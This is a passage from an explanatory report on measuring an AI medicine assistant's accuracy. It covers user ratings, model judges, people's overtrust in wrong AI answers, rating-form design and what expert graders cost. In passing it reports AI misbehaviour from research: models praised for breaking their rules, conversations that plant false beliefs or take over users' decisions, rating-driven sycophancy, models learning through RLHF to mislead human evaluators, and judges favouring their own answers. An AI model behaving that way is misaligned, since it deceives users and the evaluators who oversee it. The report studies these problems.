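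Here s describes an answer's style, such as its length, and γ is how strongly voters respond to it. The β values then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. But the regression adjusts for length whether it comes from padding or useful detail. If an answer about paracetamol is longer because it warns about cold remedies, style control may take away credit the model deserved. Adjusting for length and formatting also doesn't correct for flattery. Arena is working on a similar control for sentiment, to separate tone and emotional appeal from helpfulness.

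Longer answers don't please everyone. At Trendyol, 80.3% of users were satisfied with short answers and 66.6% with long ones, perhaps partly because harder questions get longer answers. Shoppers and people comparing chatbots may also want different things. Liu and colleagues note that people come to Arena mainly to evaluate models, and that its conversations contain more odd cases and ill-defined tasks than everyday use does. When they looked at what had prompted praise in those conversations, they found many cases where users had tried to get a model to break its rules and praised it for complying.

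### What a complaint adds

Few users respond, and those who do are unrepresentative, so clicks are a poor way to estimate how many answers are right. They can still be a good way to find out what is wrong with a particular answer. The best evidence is an experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues in which two models revised answers with planted errors, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The four types of error included swapping cause and effect and deleting a detail that the answer needed to be safe. The researchers planted each type in answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics.

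The stronger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. The weaker model's rate rose from 49.2% to 80.8% in the detailed results (the main text gives 42.7% and 77.9%). These complaints included instructions for fixing the error. In a smaller trial, a bare "wrong", which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the stronger model's rate by only 3.4 percentage points and the weaker model's by 10.3. Complaints that identified the problem but not the solution had an effect between these two. A text box is therefore more useful per response than a button, if patients are willing to type a sentence in it.

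Unlike real complaints, the simulated ones were always justified, because the model that planted the error also wrote the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, leaving out those that reflected personal taste. Revising with the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the stronger model and from 26% to 53% for the weaker one. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a model judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one, much less often than with the planted errors.

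These figures are uncertain because another model judge decided what counted as fixed. Its verdicts agreed well with a human annotator's on the planted errors (kappa = 0.81), but poorly on the 63 usable real complaints the annotator checked (kappa = 0.24). If many of its verdicts are wrong, the set of cases in which the judge being evaluated supposedly chose badly is also wrong. The measure also assumes that the user's complaint is correct. If a patient wrongly insists that a dose is too low and the model raises it, the revision may well count as a success. Some of the evaluated judge's apparent mistakes may therefore have been good decisions, and the planted errors remain the stronger evidence.

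Liu and colleagues had taken a less favourable view of complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions whose original answers had drawn complaints, either with the complaint or from scratch. A reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, then compared the two. In the Arena conversations, it chose the answer written with the complaint only 19% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues respond that such graders miss the improvements users ask for. That seems to explain part of the result, because when Liu and colleagues showed the reward model the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, though this is still no better than even.

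Liu and colleagues also trained small models on both kinds of answer. The models trained on answers written with complaints did better in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and worse in all four on the harder WildBench. A model judge scored both tests, so it may again have missed some improvements. Liu and colleagues suggest the models may also have done worse because learning to guess at unspoken wishes made them follow clear instructions less closely.

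### Shoppers and model judges

Trendyol's live shopping assistant answers shoppers' questions by drawing on earlier questions and answers about similar matters. Türkmen and Keleş took about 150,000 rated interactions with it and had four model judges predict whether the user had been satisfied. The judges agreed with the users on 64.5% to 75.0% of the answers they graded, with kappas between 0.15 and 0.27. The judge o4-mini disagreed with the user on more than a quarter of individual answers, but its estimate of overall satisfaction was 76.3%, close to the users' 77.2%, because it wrongly predicted satisfaction about as often as it wrongly predicted dissatisfaction.

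Users and judges also gave different reasons for rejecting an answer:

| Reason for dissatisfaction | Users | Four model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 62.3% | 37.4–59.1% |
| Unclear | 15.7% | 0.2–0.8% |
| Misleading or incorrect | 14.2% | 39.2–62.0% |
| Irrelevant | 7.8% | 0.4–1.8% |

The judges almost never called an answer unclear, though nearly one in six dissatisfied users did. A company that relied on the judges alone would have focused on factual errors and hardly noticed that shoppers couldn't follow some of the answers. Users missed problems too, because they couldn't see the earlier questions and answers that the assistant had drawn on. When these had little to do with the question, 61.1% of users were still satisfied, while the judges approved of between 35% and 53% of the answers.

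Türkmen and Keleş conclude that users' ratings are unreliable in such cases. They are probably right, but nobody checked the answers independently. The judges were also instructed to penalize any response other than "I don't know" when the assistant's sources were inadequate. Shoppers had no such rule, and this difference caused some of the disagreement between the two groups.

### High ratings for harmful conversations

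*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of the company's assistant Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A model flagged conversations that could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement or take over personal decisions, as when an assistant writes every message in someone's romantic relationship word for word. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these effects received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

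Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of Claude's ordinary traffic, the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users also rated whole conversations, so they may have liked the warmth or the quick help and not the parts that worried the researchers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, training a model on such ratings could reinforce the pattern, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

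Selection bias also makes trends in this data hard to interpret. The share of flagged conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people were rating it. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users submit ratings to complain about them, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings.

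The researchers also looked for conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened. Users who had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements, often with signs of regret, gave fewer thumbs-up than average, but those who had come to believe something false gave more. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this second group hadn't noticed anything wrong.

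## Unsure users who mark wrong answers as correct

Users of the medicine assistant mark 1,400 of its 2,000 wrong answers as correct each month. Some may click carelessly or to be polite, but many asked because they didn't know the answer, and are then expected to say on the rating form whether it is right.

### Judging an answer without being able to check it

Users who can't check whether an answer is correct may judge it by how it is written. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of chatbot errors, evaluators recognised fewer errors when answers were more plausible and fluent. It also notes that people trust an answer more if it is long or contains phrases such as "I am sure". *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 participants explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the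 AI's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews research in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

These cues work better with people than with language models. Someone who can write three clear paragraphs about drug interactions usually knows something about them, but a model can write just as clearly when it is wrong. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared accurate AI answers, inaccurate AI answers and doctors' answers to medical questions. It found no significant differences in length, tone or readability, so these features gave readers little help in spotting the inaccurate answers.

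Paid raters without expertise have the same problem. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers, experts and GPT-4 all tended to prefer longer texts, though the experts did so least. The crowd workers also checked facts too little and too inconsistently.

Accepting an answer is also a reasonable guess. The medicine assistant is right four times out of five, so a user who has no idea whether an answer is right does best to click "correct" every time. "Not correct" is the better guess only if the user has a warning sign that is more than four times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, and few patients have one. When a form has only two buttons, users who think an answer is probably fine will therefore mark it "correct".

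### Confidence before and after seeing the answer

A company could try to identify unsure users by asking how confident they are before they see the AI's answer, because the answer itself can raise their confidence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and measured their confidence before and after each task. In the first study, 200 people could request advice from an AI, and those who were less confident in themselves requested it more. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Those who received it ended up more confident in the AI and in themselves.

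The researchers had deleted an important step from every AI plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they often didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information, so their extra confidence was partly misplaced.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each.

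| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy, but only the explanation raised confidence, and the explanation didn't improve accuracy. Chatbots usually give both at once, so the explanation has already made users more confident by the time they rate the reply.

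Users can even be more confident after an AI gives them a wrong answer than after it gives them a right one. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), participants answered questions with help from an AI called Theta. They got 67% right when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong, but their average confidence was higher when it was wrong (5.10 versus 4.82). They also spent about eight seconds less on the questions that Theta got wrong. One possible reason is that Theta's wrong answers matched what people already believed. A company that kept only the ratings of users who felt confident afterwards could increase its share of mistaken ratings.

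### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how an AI's answer affects people's doubts. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers had chosen because it got nearly all of these questions wrong. Stronger models often got most of them right.

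In the first experiment, participants who wanted advice queried the AI live. It failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the later experiments used wrong answers saved from the first. The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically. The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank.

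| Experiment | People | No AI | AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: saved AI answers | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence question added | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminders about payment | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people with access to the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Those with access attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the second experiment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

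Paying for accuracy had a small effect. Paid participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the second experiment, payment made no significant difference to how often people declined. In the third, where a reminder accompanied every question, payment raised the rate of declining by 6 percentage points with the AI and 9 without it. Payment also led people to consult the AI a little less in both experiments. Paid participants with access to the AI got 14–17% of their answers right, compared with 7–11% for unpaid participants with access, but this was still well below the 27–33% for paid participants without it.

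The payment rule helps explain why the effect was so small. Under this rule, people who think they are more likely to be right than wrong can expect to gain money by answering. Paid participants with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, and someone who really has a 73.5% chance of being right gains about 5 cents on average by answering. Payment gives people a reason to act on their doubts, but the AI's answer had already removed many of them.

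Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But participants presumably didn't know that, and those who usually get good answers from chatbots could reasonably have expected them here too. The researchers acknowledge that the effect might be smaller or larger with an AI that is usually right.

The experiments also measured whether people adopted the AI's answers, without asking them to judge whether the AI was correct. A participant could type "green" as a best guess while doubting it, and the researchers counted even "green?" as an answer. Participants' high confidence in the second experiment suggests that many believed what they typed, but the results don't give a false acceptance rate.

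### Studies in which people rated the answers

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 undergraduates who had taken or were taking a course on digital circuits compare AI solutions to ten problems on the subject. For each problem, the students chose two of three models to compare and said which had the correct solution: one, the other, both or neither. None of the models matched the official solution on the first seven problems, yet 68% of the students' judgements labelled a wrong solution as correct. A student picking one of the four options at random would have labelled a wrong solution as correct 75% of the time.

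Some features of the study probably raised the 68%. The students knew which models they were rating and had no reward for being right. The question of which model was correct also implied that one of them was. On two of the seven problems, the official standard failed circuits that did the required job but broke restrictions on how to build them, and a student could have missed that without misunderstanding the circuit.

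In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Shekar and colleagues asked people without medical training whether answers to health questions were valid. The AI answers came from GPT-3, already an old model by then, and four doctors had sorted them by accuracy. In the experiment that asked about validity without naming the source, 96 people each read ten answers. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the answers that doctors had written. Participants also said they would be about as likely to follow the inaccurate advice as the accurate advice.

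The 87% isn't quite a false acceptance rate. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the doctors rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been incomplete or debatable rather than wrong. The participants were also only imagining being the patient. A real patient might read more carefully or be more eager to believe a reassuring answer.

In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, contestants in the German Physics Olympiad rated wrong feedback from an LLM system almost as highly as correct feedback. Thirteen of the 64 pieces of feedback on their solutions contained errors, but only two students mentioned an error in their written comments. One student who gave the lowest possible rating had solved the problem correctly, but the system had rejected the solution because the student had placed the axes in an unusual way. This student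 could spot the error because the feedback contradicted something they already knew.

The experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closest to the medicine assistant's rating form. In it, 125 people who had finished high school each judged AI answers to eight difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they rightly marked as correct or incorrect. Those who saw only the answer marked 60.4% of the correct answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones as correct.

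People accepted a much smaller share of wrong answers in this study than in the medical one. Hard exam problems may make people more suspicious than friendly health advice does. But in both studies, the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers differed by less than ten percentage points. Readers' general willingness to accept answers influenced their verdicts more than the quality of the answers did.

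### Evidence about prior confidence

These studies show that people who lack expertise accept many wrong answers, but not that the least confident among them accept the most. There is little evidence for that, because few researchers ask people how confident they are before showing them an answer and then ask whether it is correct.

Palod and colleagues similarly asked participants, before showing them each AI answer, whether they knew the solution, might be able to find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Among those who then saw only the AI's answer, people who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80.0% of the time. The other two groups did so 47.4% and 46.7% of the time, no better than chance.

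This is good evidence that people who feel unsure beforehand are worse at judging, though the groups were small. Palod and colleagues report the percentage of each group's accepted answers that were wrong, which was 29.2% for those who knew the solution and 54.3% for those who couldn't solve the problem. They don't report what share of the wrong answers each group accepted, and these percentages can't show it because they also depend on how many correct answers each group accepted. An unsure person who clicks at random and one who clicks "correct" every time are equally poor judges, but the second accepts twice as many wrong answers.

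Cohen and colleagues found that when the AI's answer differed from a participant's own, each extra point of prior confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. If the effect is the same at every step, the odds of switching for someone at the top of the scale are about one ninth of those for someone at the bottom. The 42% figure combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so some of the switches were improvements.

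Two other studies support this less directly. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people were more likely to reverse a moral judgement after reading a model's counterargument if they had been less confident or had found the question harder. Their general trust in AI made no measurable difference. Moral judgements have no answer key, so these reversals weren't necessarily mistakes. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), participants saw how confident a model was in each answer, and one commented that when they had no confidence of their own, they "relied on the AI regardless".

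### Confident and unsure users in the example

Suppose that half of the medicine assistant's users are confident before they read the answer and half are unsure. Each group asks 5,000 questions a month, and the assistant answers 4,000 of each group's questions correctly. Confident users accept 98% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Unsure users accept 92% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented, and they produce the same totals as before.

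| | Confident users | Unsure users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 3,920 of 4,000 | 3,680 of 4,000 | 7,600 of 8,000 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 500 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 1,400 of 2,000 |
| Reported share correct | 88.4% | 91.6% | 90% |
| True share correct | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Unsure users made 900 of the 1,400 false acceptances. If the company ignored their ratings, the false acceptance rate would fall from 70% to 50%, but the reported score would only fall from 90% to 88.4%, still far above the true 80%.

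The score hardly changes because two effects partly cancel out. Confident users accept wrong answers 20 percentage points less often, which lowers the score by 4 points because a fifth of the answers are wrong. They also accept correct answers 3 percentage points more often, which raises the score by 2.4 points because four fifths of the answers are correct. The net effect is a fall of 1.6 points.

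Separating the groups helps more if the company wants to find individual errors. Confident users click "not correct" 580 times, and 500 of those answers are wrong. Unsure users click it 420 times, but only 100 of those answers (24%) are wrong, barely more than the 20% the company would find by picking answers at random. If a pharmacist has time to review only some of the rejected answers, those rejected by confident users should come first.

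We have assumed so far that both groups ask equally difficult questions, but unsure users probably ask harder ones. Someone who wants to know whether to take a tablet with food may already have a good idea of the answer, while someone with kidney disease and five prescriptions may have none. A small survey by Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, gives this some support. In its last round, 73.9% of 23 students and staff at a German institute said they used AI for difficult problems, compared with 57% for simple ones. But only 48% said they used it for problems they considered complex, so use didn't rise steadily with difficulty.

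Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 wrong answers go to unsure users and 500 to confident ones. Each group accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

| | Confident users | Unsure users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Reported share correct | 93.2% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 250 | 1,350 | 1,600 |

Dropping the unsure users now raises the reported score from 92.3% to 93.2%, further from the true score. The company would lose the least reliable ratings, but also the questions on which its assistant does worst. It could use users' confidence to decide whose ratings to trust, but it would still need another evaluator for the questions that unsure users ask.

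### Changing what the form asks

The simplest change is to add a "cannot tell" button. If half of the unsure users chose it, regardless of whether the answer they were rating was right, false acceptances would fall from 1,400 to 950. The score reported from the remaining ratings would still be 89.5%. The button would mainly show which answers someone else needs to check.

Users may not press a "cannot tell" button much. Marcoccia and colleagues let everyone decline to answer, and people with access to the AI almost never did. The circuit students could choose "neither", but that meant both solutions were wrong, not that they couldn't tell. None of the studies compared the same rating form with and without a "cannot tell" button, so its effect on how often users accept wrong answers is unknown.

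Asking about confidence before showing the answer has better support, at least as a way of sorting ratings. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one question about familiarity separated people who judged well from people who were guessing. There is no comparable evidence that the question makes anyone judge better, and it could encourage guessing. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected this after their second experiment, the only one that asked for confidence ratings, because people without the AI declined only 17% of the questions. The share returned to 32% in a new experiment without the ratings, but that experiment also had different participants. Their form asked for confidence after each answer, so a question asked beforehand might have a different effect.

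A more demanding version has users write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Cohen and colleagues did this with their puzzles, but everyone in the study answered first, so it can't show how people would have done without that step. Writing an answer first at least makes disagreement with the AI visible. But it doesn't help a patient who has no idea whether two medicines can safely be taken together, and who may stop using an assistant that asks for a guess first.

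Having some independent information may help users more than making a guess. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about short videos. Some had an AI assistant that gave correct answers in the first two rounds and mostly false ones in the third. Among participants who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, the false answers lowered accuracy to about 20%, which was 29 to 32 percentage points below that of people with no AI. Among those who had watched it, the drop was only 5 to 9 points. Average confidence was about the same whether people had a helpful AI, a deceptive one or none.

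People chose whether to watch, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Still, the result suggests showing patients the relevant passage of the leaflet next to the rating buttons. Sending them to search the web may be less helpful. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, let people research GPT-4's answers online and found that they became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. People who already have an answer in mind tend to notice what supports it.

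### Paying for correct verdicts

Paying raters for accuracy is practical when they are hired but not when they are patients, and the evidence that it helps is weak even for hired raters. Recchia and colleagues found that financial incentives had no significant effect. Palod and colleagues paid all their participants for accuracy, and they still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

A poorly designed bonus can also discourage people from admitting doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators judged whether programs were correct. A fully confident verdict earned them $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong, while saying they were unsure earned $2. An evaluator who had no idea could expect $5 by claiming certainty, but only $2 by admitting doubt. Evaluators accepted more wrong outputs after the model had gone through RLHF, a method that trains models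 on human ratings. The payment rule can't explain this increase, because it was the same before and after training.

The rule that Marcoccia and colleagues used wouldn't work for a rating form either. With only two possible verdicts, a rater's best guess is at least 50% likely to be right, so "cannot tell" is never the better choice when gains and losses are equal. If a wrong verdict lost four times as many points as a right one gained, raters would do best to choose "cannot tell" unless they were more than 80% sure. But a rater who was 90% sure because the answer was fluent would still mark it correct.

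### Showing arguments for and against the answer

An explanation can give users something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Palod and colleagues showed different groups the answer alone, a reasoning trace (the text the model generated before its answer), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. The table applies four of these groups' acceptance rates to the medicine assistant's 8,000 correct and 2,000 wrong answers. The numbers are only an illustration, because patients wouldn't behave exactly like people judging exam problems.

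| What users see | Share of wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 1,084 | 3,168 |
| Answer with reasoning trace | 54.0% | 1,080 | 2,000 |
| Answer with arguments for it | 58.0% | 1,160 | 2,080 |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 46.9% | 938 | 2,584 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who saw the reasoning trace were right equally often, 60.4% of the time. Those who saw both sides did accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters more when the subject is medicines. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 46.9% and 54.2% could be chance.

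Recchia and colleagues tested a similar idea with 192 people, who discussed difficult questions with GPT-4 before choosing between two answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for each answer. This helped when the model was wrong but did not improve results overall. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so gains on the questions it got wrong had relatively little effect.

Showing arguments on both sides may suit unsure users better than confident ones. Participants who thought they might solve the problem with more time gave the right verdict 64.0% of the time when they saw the arguments, compared with 47.4% when they saw the answer alone. Those who said they already knew the solution were right 61.5% of the time with the arguments and 80.0% with the answer alone. These groups were small, but a well-written objection could plausibly make people doubt something they know.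 A company could first ask users how confident they are, then show the arguments only to those who are unsure.

Explanations also seem to work better when readers can check them. In a later experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from the US law school admission test. When the AI was wrong, participants rejected its answer and found the right one 27.5% of the time if they saw only the answer, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw an AI-written explanation. These questions contain everything needed to follow the argument, so a careful reader can find the faulty step, whereas an explanation of a drug interaction usually relies on facts that the patient doesn't have.

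Users' preferences are a poor guide to which explanation to show. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants found the one-sided explanation helpful 83.0% of the time and the two-sided one 72.4% of the time, but the one-sided explanation led people to accept the most wrong answers.

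## Recruiting and paying experts

Questions from unsure users need an evaluator who knows the subject. For the medicine assistant, the company has to find, test and train pharmacists before it can rely on their verdicts. OpenAI did this with experts for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

### Deciding who counts as an expert

Writing down the required qualifications before looking at applicants makes a company less likely to lower them when candidates are scarce. For GDPval, OpenAI required the experts who wrote the tasks to have at least four years in the occupation and a CV that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. The people it chose had 14 years of experience on average. OpenAI found additional experts in the same occupations to do the grading.

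A company can also accept several kinds of background. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 experts rated how well AI could do different kinds of work. They were doctoral students specialising in language models or related fields, people with computer science doctorates and AI expertise, or practitioners who had worked with AI systems in industry. The medicine company might require registration as a pharmacist and four years of serving the public. A researcher who develops drugs may know more chemistry than a high-street pharmacist, but has probably had fewer conversations about missed doses.

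Years of experience don't guarantee good work, though they are easy to check. In *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 34 finance professionals valued a fictional tyre manufacturer with ChatGPT's help, and experts graded their reports. Participants with more years of experience tended to get lower grades, after adjusting for seniority and use of the AI's content. The group was small, and valuing a company is a different job from grading a valuation, but the result is a reason to test applicants instead of relying on their CVs.

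Recruiters sometimes use the word "expert" loosely. Mercor, which finds professionals to train and evaluate AI models, advertises for domain experts in *Expert Model Trainer* but also welcomes any academic or working professional with strong research skills. Buyers and readers of expert verdicts therefore need to know who gave them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires developers to state the graders' qualifications and employers and give some information about how far the graders agreed. To comply fully, developers must also say how many graders they used, how they recruited them and whether they trained them.

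### Finding and testing candidates

A company can recruit experts itself or go through a platform. Lepine and colleagues used Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to hire graders with a median of 18 years' experience. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen between such professionals and AI developers.

OpenAI required applicants to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and chose fewer than 10% of them to write tasks. Every occupation had at least five qualified people. If the medicine company were equally selective, it would need more than 50 applicants to find five pharmacists.

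Platforms screen applicants more quickly. According to Fortune (2026), an AI interviews Mercor's applicants about their field, and the company's staff then review the interview. For Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job writing research questions and evaluation materials, the interview lasts three minutes and a short paid assessment follows. Three minutes is hardly enough to test whether someone understands drug interactions, so the screening depends mostly on the assessment. For graders, the best assessment is probably a paid trial in which they grade AI answers against a rubric, as they would in the job.

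The medicine company could first look applicants up in the public register of pharmacists, which is the cheapest check, and then give only the most promising ones a paid trial. It can create wrong answers for the trial by changing a dose or deleting a warning in correct ones. About half of the answers should be wrong. With the assistant's usual mix, a trial of 20 answers would include only about four wrong ones, and an applicant who accepted everything would score 80%.

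Suppose the trial has ten correct and ten wrong answers, and applicants fail if they accept more than two of the wrong ones. Someone who accepts 10% of wrong answers has a 93% chance of passing, and someone who accepts 40% has a 17% chance. The company also needs a limit on how many correct answers applicants may reject, or it will hire people who reject everything. At 15 minutes per answer and $100 an hour, the trial costs $500 per applicant.

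### Training them to grade alike

Even good pharmacists may interpret the same rubric differently. One might fail an answer that leaves out the warning about cold remedies, while another might treat the warning as optional. Training can help them find these differences before they affect the results.

In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), two graders with English degrees scored people's interpretations of poems. They first attended two-hour training sessions, where they used pilot study data to agree on what the rubric meant. Both then graded the responses of the same 70 of about 400 participants. They agreed 85.4% of the time on whether participants had identified a poem's features. Their scores for the quality of interpretation and writing had an intraclass correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean identical scores. The researchers' target was at least 0.70.

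A check like this only tests whether graders apply the rubric the same way. Two pharmacists who had learned the same outdated rule about ibuprofen would pass it. The company should therefore also check their verdicts on answers in which it has planted errors, including some the pharmacists didn't see in the trial.

### The work of grading GDPval

An average GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours and may involve a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Expert graders read the request and any files that came with it, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained the ranking. The main results come from comparing a model's work with a human professional's. The experts could sometimes guess which was which. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

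For each of 220 tasks, OpenAI collected three outputs from each model and had three experts grade each output, making 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average. If experts made each comparison separately and took exactly an hour, grading one model would take 1,980 hours, nearly a full working year for one person.

The grading could also have taken longer, since experts needed 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time. At that speed, 1,980 comparisons would take about 3,600 hours. But experts who already know a task's files are presumably faster, and they could rank several outputs together. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a first grading cost $86, which comes to about $170,000 for 1,980 comparisons. They used median US wages, which they say probably understate what such experienced people cost. Grading was still much cheaper than doing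 the work, which took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361 on average.

Despite this effort, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. OpenAI also built an automated grader using GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. The gap looks small partly because even random verdicts would agree about half the time. The grader's figure also leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which it couldn't grade reliably, for instance because they required internet access.

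The automated grader agreed less with experts when grading outputs from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. A developer using such a grader to compare its models with a competitor's could therefore get a misleading ranking. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the grader as a faster and cheaper option but don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

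### What experts charge

AI developers now compete for some specialists by offering rates close to those of private practice. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing an October report by Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor's website gives a lower average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune.

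*The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, is the broadest comparison and uses advertised pay from the platforms' job boards. AITraining.jobs is also a job board, so it benefits when this work looks attractive. The table shows the lowest and highest median advertised pay among the platforms on 4 December 2026.

| Field | Lowest-paying platform, per hour | Highest-paying platform, per hour |
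|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Some of these gaps probably arise because platforms hire in different countries and at different levels of seniority. But location can't explain all of them, since among law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, one platform's median was $300 and another's was $24. The figures cover writing tasks and training data as well as grading, and workers don't always earn the advertised rate.

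### The bill for the medicine assistant

The medicine company wants two pharmacists to grade each answer independently, because a second verdict can reveal a mistake in the first. It allows 15 minutes per verdict, enough to open the leaflet, check for interactions and write a reason. At $100 an hour, each verdict costs $25, so grading each answer costs $50.

| | 400 answers a month | All 10,000 answers |
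|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' time | 200 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Cost at $37 an hour | $7,400 | $185,000 |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost at $180 an hour | $36,000 | $900,000 |

Five pharmacists working about ten hours a week could grade the 400 answers. Grading all 10,000 would take about 29 people working full time. If the company picks the 400 at random and the pharmacists make no mistakes, their grades would estimate the share of correct answers to within about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to show the users' figure of 90% is wrong, but it leaves 9,600 answers unchecked.

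The time per verdict matters as much as the hourly rate. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* took about four minutes to judge an answer as a whole. At that speed, the bill for 400 answers would fall from $20,000 to about $5,300. Whether the saving is worth it depends on which errors the pharmacists would miss by not opening the leaflet. Both totals exclude the $5,000 trial, the training and any platform fee.

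How the company pays experts can also affect their work. Lepine and colleagues paid their graders per report, and each report required 404 judgements: three ratings and a yes-or-no verdict for each of 101 subtasks. A fixed fee makes costs predictable but rewards graders for rushing. An hourly rate removes that incentive, but the company then has to check for graders who take longer than they need.

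### Working conditions

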